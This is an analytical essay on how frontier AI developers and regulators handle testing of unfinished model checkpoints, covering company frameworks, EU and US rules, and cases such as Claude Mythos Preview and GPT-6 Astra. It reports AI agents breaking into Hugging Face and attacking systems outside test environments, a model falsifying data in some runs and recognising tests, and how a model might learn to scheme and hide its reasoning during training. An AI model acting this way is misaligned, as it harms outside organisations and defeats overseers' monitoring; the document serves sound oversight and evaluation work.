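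Some outsiders preferred OpenAI's interval. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* pointed out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. It concluded that a threefold increase or less might change a model's risks. That would make Anthropic's fourfold interval potentially unsafe and OpenAI's wiser, if OpenAI could stick to it.

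The arithmetic supports part of this argument. During a fivefold increase, tests at every doubling give at least two results, while tests at every quadrupling may give only one. If that one comes near the start, the developer sees almost none of the change. But in-context learning isn't dangerous in itself, and the example doesn't show how often a dangerous skill appears so quickly. More frequent tests also don't help if an unfinished model scores zero on all of them.

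*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the beta version, raised the question of elicitation. No team can find every capability that internet users will discover after a release, so a company has to leave room in its thresholds for later discoveries. The commentary approved of having separate thresholds for deployment and further training. This matters for an unfinished model because someone might steal the weights before launch, and a threshold that only blocks the launch doesn't prevent that.

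### From compute to stages of training

OpenAI kept the distinction in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches the High level can't be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model under development reaches Critical, the higher level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

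OpenAI has to recognise that a model has reached the Critical level while it is still in development to apply the Critical rule in time. If a test understates a checkpoint's ability, the company will put the safeguards in place too late. Understating ability at the High level can do less damage, as long as the company tests the finished model again before release.

OpenAI also wanted tests it could run more often. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. This is a good argument against relying on compute alone to decide when to test. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 added only about a fifth to the compute used for pre-training, so a rule that required a new test at every doubling of raw compute would not have triggered one. Effective compute should capture such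 gains in principle, but only if the developer measures it on tasks where the gains appear.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, calls the new version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified". It praises the attention to misaligned models in internal use. Its main criticism of the safeguards is that the framework doesn't specify how sure the company must be that they work, which makes the commitment weak. The same omission could affect tests, because a developer that has to be 95% sure a checkpoint is below Critical will do much more elicitation than one that only needs to find no sign of danger.

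OpenAI announced further changes in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company said both made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

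According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, introducing safeguards earlier in development and requiring stronger ones than before when it scaled up post-training. Tying safeguards to a stage of training helps because a model about to undergo a large RL run gets better security even if a test of the current checkpoint misses the abilities that RL will bring out. The disadvantage is that harmless models get the same burdensome safeguards.

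In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It applies to models that the company has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### The same stages, different intervals

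Google DeepMind chose the widest interval of the three companies. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. These "early-warning evaluations" were supposed to leave a large enough buffer for the model to stay below the threshold until the next round, but the framework didn't specify the buffer's size. In the February 2025 version, the company replaced both intervals with a general intention to test its most powerful models regularly.

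An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the frameworks of these three developers. All three planned evaluations that would bring out a model's full capabilities, typically during training and before and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards weren't good enough.

Despite the broad agreement, developers differed greatly in how often they would test. While effective compute grows by a factor of 100, a developer that tests at every twofold increase gets six results, one that tests at every fourfold increase gets three, and one that tests at every sixfold increase gets two. The developer with the widest interval would therefore need the largest buffer.

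### Is a fixed interval worth keeping?

Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to faster progress in post-training. Anthropic gave its teams more time for each comprehensive test, while OpenAI wanted tests that it could run more often. A developer can combine the two approaches by running automated tests on lightly tuned copies at a fixed interval and saving its experts for the checkpoints that do well. Anthropic had suggested testing in stages in 2023, and its preliminary assessments in version 2.2 followed the same idea.

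A fixed interval also makes lapses easier to see. Because the policy had set a date, Anthropic could report that it had finished its tests three days late. Under version 3.4, an outside organisation reviews about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. It can check whether a Risk Report came out on time, but it can't identify a missed test during training if the policy set no date for one.

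Fixed rules can lead a company to run a poor test just to meet a deadline, or to keep using a method that no longer works. These drawbacks are stronger arguments against prescribing the method than against prescribing the date. A framework could require some test of every large training run at set points and let the testers choose the method, as long as they explain their choice.

The table compares the frameworks in order of publication.

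| Framework | When tests or reports are due | Which models, and what elicitation | Safety buffer | If a model reaches the limit during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, including mid-run, and every three months | Checkpoints after fine-tuning; close to the best known techniques | Sixfold | Activate the next level's safeguards, or pause |
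| *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, on the beta version (December 2023) | At least every twofold increase in effective compute | Models fine-tuned for the danger, with and without safeguards | No fixed size | A separate threshold applies to further training |
| Google DeepMind, first version (May 2024) | Every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Frontier models; no set minimum | Intended, but no fixed size | Plan a response |
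| OpenAI (April 2025) | More frequent tests, partly automated | Models in development and before release | No fixed size | Apply safeguards during development if the model is Critical |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Every fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements | Versions without safety training; at least basic fine-tuning | Some headroom, but no fixed size | Use interim measures; pause any run that catches up with a model whose security isn't ready |
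| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months | Public models and some internal ones; no set minimum | None stated | Promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |

The main change is that developers now rely less on fixed testing points and more on their own judgement. Anthropic's required reports also shifted from covering models in training to covering models in use. OpenAI's plans from August 2026 emphasize training again, but through safeguards that apply at each stage.

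## What do laws and codes require while a model is still in training?

The EU, California and New York all let developers decide when to test a model during training. The EU's voluntary code goes furthest, requiring developers who sign it to choose those times in advance and justify them. The two state laws mostly concern internal use and release.

### When the EU's duties begin

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 of the Act, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattacks, and assess and reduce risks from its development, release or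 use. The article covers risks from development, but it doesn't mention checkpoints or elicitation.

Whether these duties apply before release is disputed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in research, development or prototyping that aren't on the market yet. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* therefore concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

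The European Commission, which enforces these rules, took a broader view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards. The developer has to assess risks throughout, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

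The duty to notify the Commission can clearly arise before training ends. A developer has to estimate the training compute before the large run starts, and give notice within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ calculations. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep tracking the total, because RL can push it past that threshold. For example, if pre-training takes 9 × 10²⁴ calculations and RL adds a fifth as much, as it did for DeepSeek's R1, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁵. Compute for evaluations doesn't count, and light fine-tuning of a copy that the tester later deletes presumably doesn't either.

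### Trigger points and lighter tests

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is part of a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted. Developers can follow it to show that they meet Article 55. Those who sign must write a safety framework that names and justifies "trigger points" for testing. They can define these points by time, training compute or stage of development, or by a change in who can use the model or which tools it has.

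A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that its model will cross the compute threshold. A signatory must then finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying. A new developer therefore has about six weeks in total, and may have to choose its trigger points before pre-training ends.

The tests at these points can be "lighter-touch", such as automated benchmarks. If the results are worrying, the developer must look more closely or carry out a full risk assessment. Apart from that, the Code requires a full assessment before release and when something seriously undermines the case that the model is safe. A developer's most capable models on the market also need one every six months in most cases.

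Lighter tests are exempt from the Code's standards for evaluations, including its elicitation standard. A developer could apparently run a base model in an ordinary scaffold, record a score of zero and carry on training. One could argue against this from the Code's introductory principles, although they are general and the exemption is explicit. According to those principles, developers will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk, and a test that base models fail whatever their abilities can't rule out any risk.

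Developers may do more than laws and codes require. An example framework by METR (2025) sets trigger points throughout development for both full and lighter evaluations.

### The elicitation standard

In a full assessment, testers have to use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of understating the model's abilities or being deceived by it. The Code's examples of elicitation methods include better scaffolds, more computing time for each answer, prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

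It also requires testers, at minimum, to match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about and the tools and scaffolds the developer plans to use with the model. The second requirement rules out testing a future programming agent only on exam questions.

Testers also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that does not refuse requests, and enough engineering support to find software faults that lower scores. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is too long to repeat at every checkpoint, so some exemption for tests during training is reasonable. However, the Code could have required a short fine-tuning run instead of the whole procedure.

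### A safety margin without a number

Signatories must define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the test, weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments and the possible failure of safeguards.

The first two items correspond to the growth and elicitation factors used to calculate safety buffers, and a developer can estimate the third from its own earlier models.

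The Code doesn't set a minimum size for the margin. A developer has to explain its choice in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must also outline how the developer expects to improve the model over the next six months.

A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it can foresee that they will soon be unacceptable, it has to act before proceeding. So in principle, a forecast could be enough to require a pause in training, even if the current checkpoint is harmless.

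The Code also requires security for unreleased weights, including encryption and a register of every copy. A developer must consider the model's expected capabilities as well as its current ones when deciding which attackers to protect against. This is the right approach because a thief could finish training a stolen checkpoint.

However, the Code exempts a model from the security rules if it is less capable than some model whose weights are public, and it doesn't specify how to compare the two. An untuned checkpoint might qualify for the exemption just because it can't yet call tools. The AI Office might well reject that reading, since it would defeat the purpose of considering expected capabilities.

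### Signatures and enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers who haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, order a recall and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

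The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and another on copyright and training data. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models hacked outside organisations. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

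OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did this during tests, which raised the question of whether the Act covers unreleased models. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This is a narrower answer than the 2025 guidelines suggest. If the Commission keeps to it, a developer that tests its checkpoints badly may face no consequences until release or an accident. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover models in testing at all.

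It is also unclear how far the Act covers internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that gives its staff an agent built on a model with systemic risk may therefore come under the Act before any customer can use it.

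The Commission is also preparing to check developers' claims itself. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026), citing the news site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Recalling a finished model can't protect a checkpoint that someone has already stolen.

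### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's four requirements: a published safety framework, a report before a new frontier model becomes available to third parties, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reports of critical safety incidents.

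Two of these four requirements affect models before release. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights and governs internal use. The company must also send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments. None of the four sets a testing interval for checkpoints or a standard for elicitation.

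According to the bill summary published by CalMatters, a large developer must implement its framework as well as publish it, so a promise in the framework to run tests during training has some legal force. But this requirement doesn't cover tests that a framework doesn't promise, and developers have been removing fixed testing intervals from their frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state and requires large developers to publish safety protocols. The act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, so a company that has already trained one is covered while it trains the next.

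Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's law in many respects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that both states now count a company as a large developer if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The amendment cut New York's maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Leaving a cluster of 100,000 processors idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million, so the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to pause training for a test.

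### One model under each set of rules

Suppose that in 2027 a large developer that has signed the Code trains a model covered by all three laws. The model does badly on a light test in March. By May, RL has taught it to break into well-defended networks, but nobody has tested for this. Staff start using it in June, and the company plans to release it in August.

| Point in development | EU, for a company that follows the Code | California |
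|---|---|---|
| January: planning | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ calculations; have a framework with trigger points | Have a published framework |
| March: light test in mid-run | Run the test if this is a trigger point; no elicitation standard applies | Do whatever the company's own framework promises |
| May: dangerous ability after RL | Test again if this is a trigger point; if the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards before continuing | Secure the unreleased weights as the framework describes; no fixed date for a test |
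| June: internal use | Use the model only if the risks are acceptable | Manage the risks as the framework describes and send the state summaries of risk assessments |
| August: release | Complete a full assessment with state-of-the-art elicitation and send the AI Office a Model Report | Publish a report before third parties get access |

New York's requirements should be much the same as California's, since its amended law follows California's so closely.

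In this example, the company could have a dangerous model for three months without knowing it. Under the Code, a trigger point at the end of RL would probably prevent this if the test used good elicitation. A developer planning a long RL run would find it hard to justify leaving this trigger point out of its framework, because it already knows RL can add abilities. In California, the company could apparently comply without testing the model in May, as long as its framework didn't promise a test then.

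A developer that hasn't signed the Code still has the duties in Article 55 but isn't bound by the Code's trigger points. It has to convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate. If the Commission doesn't apply the rules during testing, the developer may not have to defend the March test until the model is on the market.

If, however, the model escapes its test environment in May and attacks a European company, the Code requires the developer to file a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission would consider the Act to apply even though the model is unreleased. California also requires a report if the attack counts as a critical safety incident.

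The Code is stricter if the dangerous ability appears only when the company resumes RL after release. If further post-training seriously undermines the original case for safety, the company must complete a new full assessment before customers get the improved version.

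## What have developers and outside testers done with unfinished models?

Developers test checkpoints, and some publish results for several versions of one model. Most of these results come from late in post-training, when the model can already follow instructions and use tools, so it avoids the zero scores that base models get in ordinary scaffolds. But even a late checkpoint can be weaker than the released model.

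### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners, who used it to find flaws in their own software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of this model on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

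Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still do this much better on The Last Ones about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes luck a less likely explanation, and so does Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the version given to partners was much stronger than an early internal checkpoint. The early checkpoint was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

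That difference confused the public debate. Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI thinks they were partly right, because some benchmark results came from the early checkpoint. The partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the stronger checkpoint, which had six successes, was the one Anthropic had given the partners. They received it on 7 April, so AISI's first published result understated a model that was already in use.

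How much the improvement matters depends on the measure. Under a 50% pass mark, like the one Anthropic used for autonomous replication in 2023, only the newer checkpoint would have crossed the threshold. The difference is smaller for an attacker who can try five times. If the observed success rates are right and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 83% to 99%.

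Both results could underestimate or overestimate the real danger. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, although the earlier checkpoint was still improving at that point. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts.

### Which versions do developers report?

Developers publish their test results in a system card, a report released with a new model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested the final release candidate and several snapshots from different points in training. Some snapshots had been through broad safety training, and others were refusal-free, or "helpful-only". This covers more of the model's development than a single test at the end, though outsiders can't tell from it how early the first snapshot was.

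Other developers reported less, at least until recently. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed what companies had published by March 2025:

| Developer and model | Version in the published safety tests |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | With and without safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | A "low-refusal" version only, with no refusal rate |
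| Google, Gemini 1.5 | With safeguards only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear for chemical and biological risks |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No detailed tests of either version |

Google's omission mattered because its customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked, which made the safeguards easy to remove. The outside testers AISI and METR made a similar omission, mostly testing models through the companies' public interfaces with the safeguards on. METR tested o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way.

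Bowen and colleagues want companies to report results both with and without safeguards, because either one alone can mislead. If a model scores 10% on a dangerous task with its safeguards on, it may be incapable or it may be refusing. The same score without safeguards would suggest that it is incapable, while a score of 60% would show that the safeguards are working and that a stolen copy would be dangerous. Testing the safeguards is useful even if the model is harmless, because the developer may rely on the same methods for its next model.

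One proposal would have companies test a version of the model without safeguards and disclose the results to approved government bodies, with standard methods and a minimum level of public reporting. But many developers train a model to be capable and to refuse at the same time, so a version without safeguards may never have existed. These developers have to make one specially for the test.

### What refusals do to a score

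OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much refusals can affect test scores. OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge on the ordinary model. It then recalculated the scores with every refusal counted as a success, which gives a cautious upper estimate. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. The fourth column applies that method to OpenAI's results, on the assumption that OpenAI originally marked refusals as wrong. All figures are percentages.

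| Test | Original score | Refusals counted as right | Refusals left out | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 63.1 | 60.2 | 31 |
| Published protocols | 41.4 | 45.4 | 43.1 | 54 |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 80 |
| Unpublished protocols | 48.4 | 63.5 | 57.0 | 36.4 |

On the hands-on test, the original score is well below the threshold, and both corrected scores are above it. This is the only one of the four tests where ignoring refusals would change the outcome. The choice of correction method doesn't change the outcome on any of them. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology.

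OpenAI also used a helpful-only version for some tests of the Critical level in biology. The helpful-only version did slightly better than the ordinary model on two of three new tests and slightly worse on the third, and neither came near the thresholds. Refusals evidently did not keep those scores low. Better elicitation might still have raised them, which is why OpenAI describes all its capability scores as lower bounds.

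Testing unfinished versions also helped OpenAI find a faulty test. The model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and it wasn't told how many were right. Some interim checkpoints inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that only one was. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its production safeguards would probably have prevented the attack. The test lacked some protections that applied when customers used the model.

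Outside testers have had similar trouble. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that agents in an AISI exercise took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how the models behave in ordinary use. Investigators found no real-world harm.

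AISI later put Astra through a fully simulated version of such a test. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. With clearer instructions against using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much that suspicion affected its behaviour.

None of these cases required a public release, so a developer that waits until launch to test for dangerous capabilities can't count on avoiding harm before then. Early tests also need secure environments, because a capable model can do damage during a test.

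### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's response to Astra's test results is the best-documented case of a developer acting on tests of an unreleased model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It based this on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

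OpenAI imposed restrictions before it had a firm result. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the level, and it began the release two days later.

| Date in 2026 | Finding or event | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| July and after | Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses research runs that can execute code or reach the internet, and later pauses RL on its latest models for two weeks |
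| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out Critical | It pauses all Astra work that doesn't meet new security rules and monitors every use of Astra with tools |
| 18 August | Assessment continues | Many Astra workloads are still paused, and the largest planned RL run is on hold |
| 28 August | New requirements for large RL runs are in place | OpenAI restarts the large run but holds back some smaller ones |
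| 1 September | Astra is Critical | OpenAI plans to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first |
| 3 September | Release begins | A limited set of organisations gets access first, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* |

OpenAI gathered much more evidence in August. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from known flaws in a browser component, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

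Company experts also gave Astra long assignments attacking a real browser and a real operating system. They supervised for safety but contributed no ideas. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. That version of the browser turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

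An outside company, Irregular, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven in the "Elite" group and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. The two companies' findings are compatible because their targets and set-ups differed. OpenAI used its highest reasoning setting and let Astra run up to 64 helper agents. Still, Irregular's results alone would have made a weaker case for calling Astra Critical.

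Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that no model had reached the Critical level before. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and limited who could access them to meet its framework's rule for Critical models in development. It also required new versions to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its limits, before staff could use them. Internal use was restricted for an initial period.

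OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. A harmful action could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flags it.

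It is encouraging that OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence and treated doubt as a reason for more protection. But in its August announcements it did not disclose which checkpoint it had tested or how much training remained. Astra may have had the dangerous ability for some time before 7 August. Some of its training had already stopped by then because of the Hugging Face incident, which didn't involve Astra, so part of the early protection was accidental.

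### Three days with a near-final model

Outside testers usually get access late and briefly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. For two of those days, it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most full evaluations.

In one of Apollo Research's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo Research didn't treat low rates like this as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because its visit was short and Astra often recognised that it was in a test. AISI was also short of time and couldn't complete some of its planned tests with agents.

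SecureBio had better access to Astra and tested a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two versions with safeguards. On six tasks that involved reproducing published biological AI models, the helpful-only checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, SecureBio had access only to late versions of Astra, not to the training run.

Outside testers can also lose access. After the incidents with its models, Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls, and eWeek reports that it kept its latest model out of AISI's pre-release testing. That may have been a reasonable precaution against another accident, but it also removed an independent check. OpenAI instead recommended security measures to its outside testers so that they could continue.

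### Assessing the whole training run

Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders examine training itself, in what it calls a training-run assessment. The proposal mainly concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Scheming may be less visible in the finished model than in a checkpoint, whereas the usual worry about capabilities is that a checkpoint shows less than the finished model.

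The argument depends on how a model would learn to scheme. At first, it would probably have to work out in its written reasoning how to satisfy the training process without giving up its own goals. With practice, it might no longer need to write this down, or further training might remove the visible signs but leave the goals. A tester would then have to catch the behaviour partway through training. The proposal gives a roughly 50% or higher chance, with great uncertainty, that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect afterwards.

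OpenAI measured how often Astra's written reasoning mentioned graders, rewards or monitoring at different points in training, and found a slight increase that varied with the training data. This shows that a developer can follow a behaviour through a training run, although such reasoning isn't scheming.

Apollo Research describes three levels of access:

| Level | What the assessor examines | What it could reveal | Main secrecy problem |
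|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Intermediate checkpoints and their written reasoning | Behaviour that later disappears | Competitors could train on reasoning copied in bulk |
| Data inspections | SFT examples, RL tasks, rewards and the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | The assessor may learn valuable methods |
| Process reviews | A record of what the developer noticed and changed | Whether the developer repeatedly trained warning signs away | Smaller, because the developer can redact the record |

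A review of the training process could find a problem that would not show up in the checkpoints or the data. Suppose a developer sees disturbing reasoning from a model, adds training examples with more pleasant reasoning, and repeats this whenever the problem returns. Each correction may be sensible, but together they could teach the model to hide its reasoning, and nobody yet knows how much correction it would take to cause this.

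Secrecy is the most serious objection, since training methods are among a developer's most valuable assets. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk from information that fits in a few sentences. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping the work on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. But an assessor could remember a training method, so the developer would have to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect it. To limit the risk, the developer could start with an old training run, or share only the data from between two checkpoints that behave differently.

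Time should be less of a problem than it is for tests before release, because an assessor can study early checkpoints while training continues and need not delay the launch. But the developer's staff would still have to prepare the data and answer questions, and Apollo Research itself says the teams that work on a model's alignment are already rushed.

The necessary expertise is also hard to build. Outsiders need to see training runs to develop good methods, but developers have little reason to share their runs until those methods exist. Nobody has observed a real case of the kind of scheming the proposal is about, so there is no known example to test a method on. Apollo Research hopes to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in their becoming standard, but it is open about these difficulties.

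To help with dangerous capabilities, the proposal would also need to let assessors fine-tune the checkpoints or ask the developer to do so. Its checkpoint tests measure what a model tends to do, not the most it can do, and an untuned checkpoint could still fail a capability test because of the test's format.

Apollo Research thinks developers should start immediately with the simplest version, in which an outside group supplies the tests and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints. The weights never leave the company, but outsiders have to trust it to choose representative checkpoints and return complete results.
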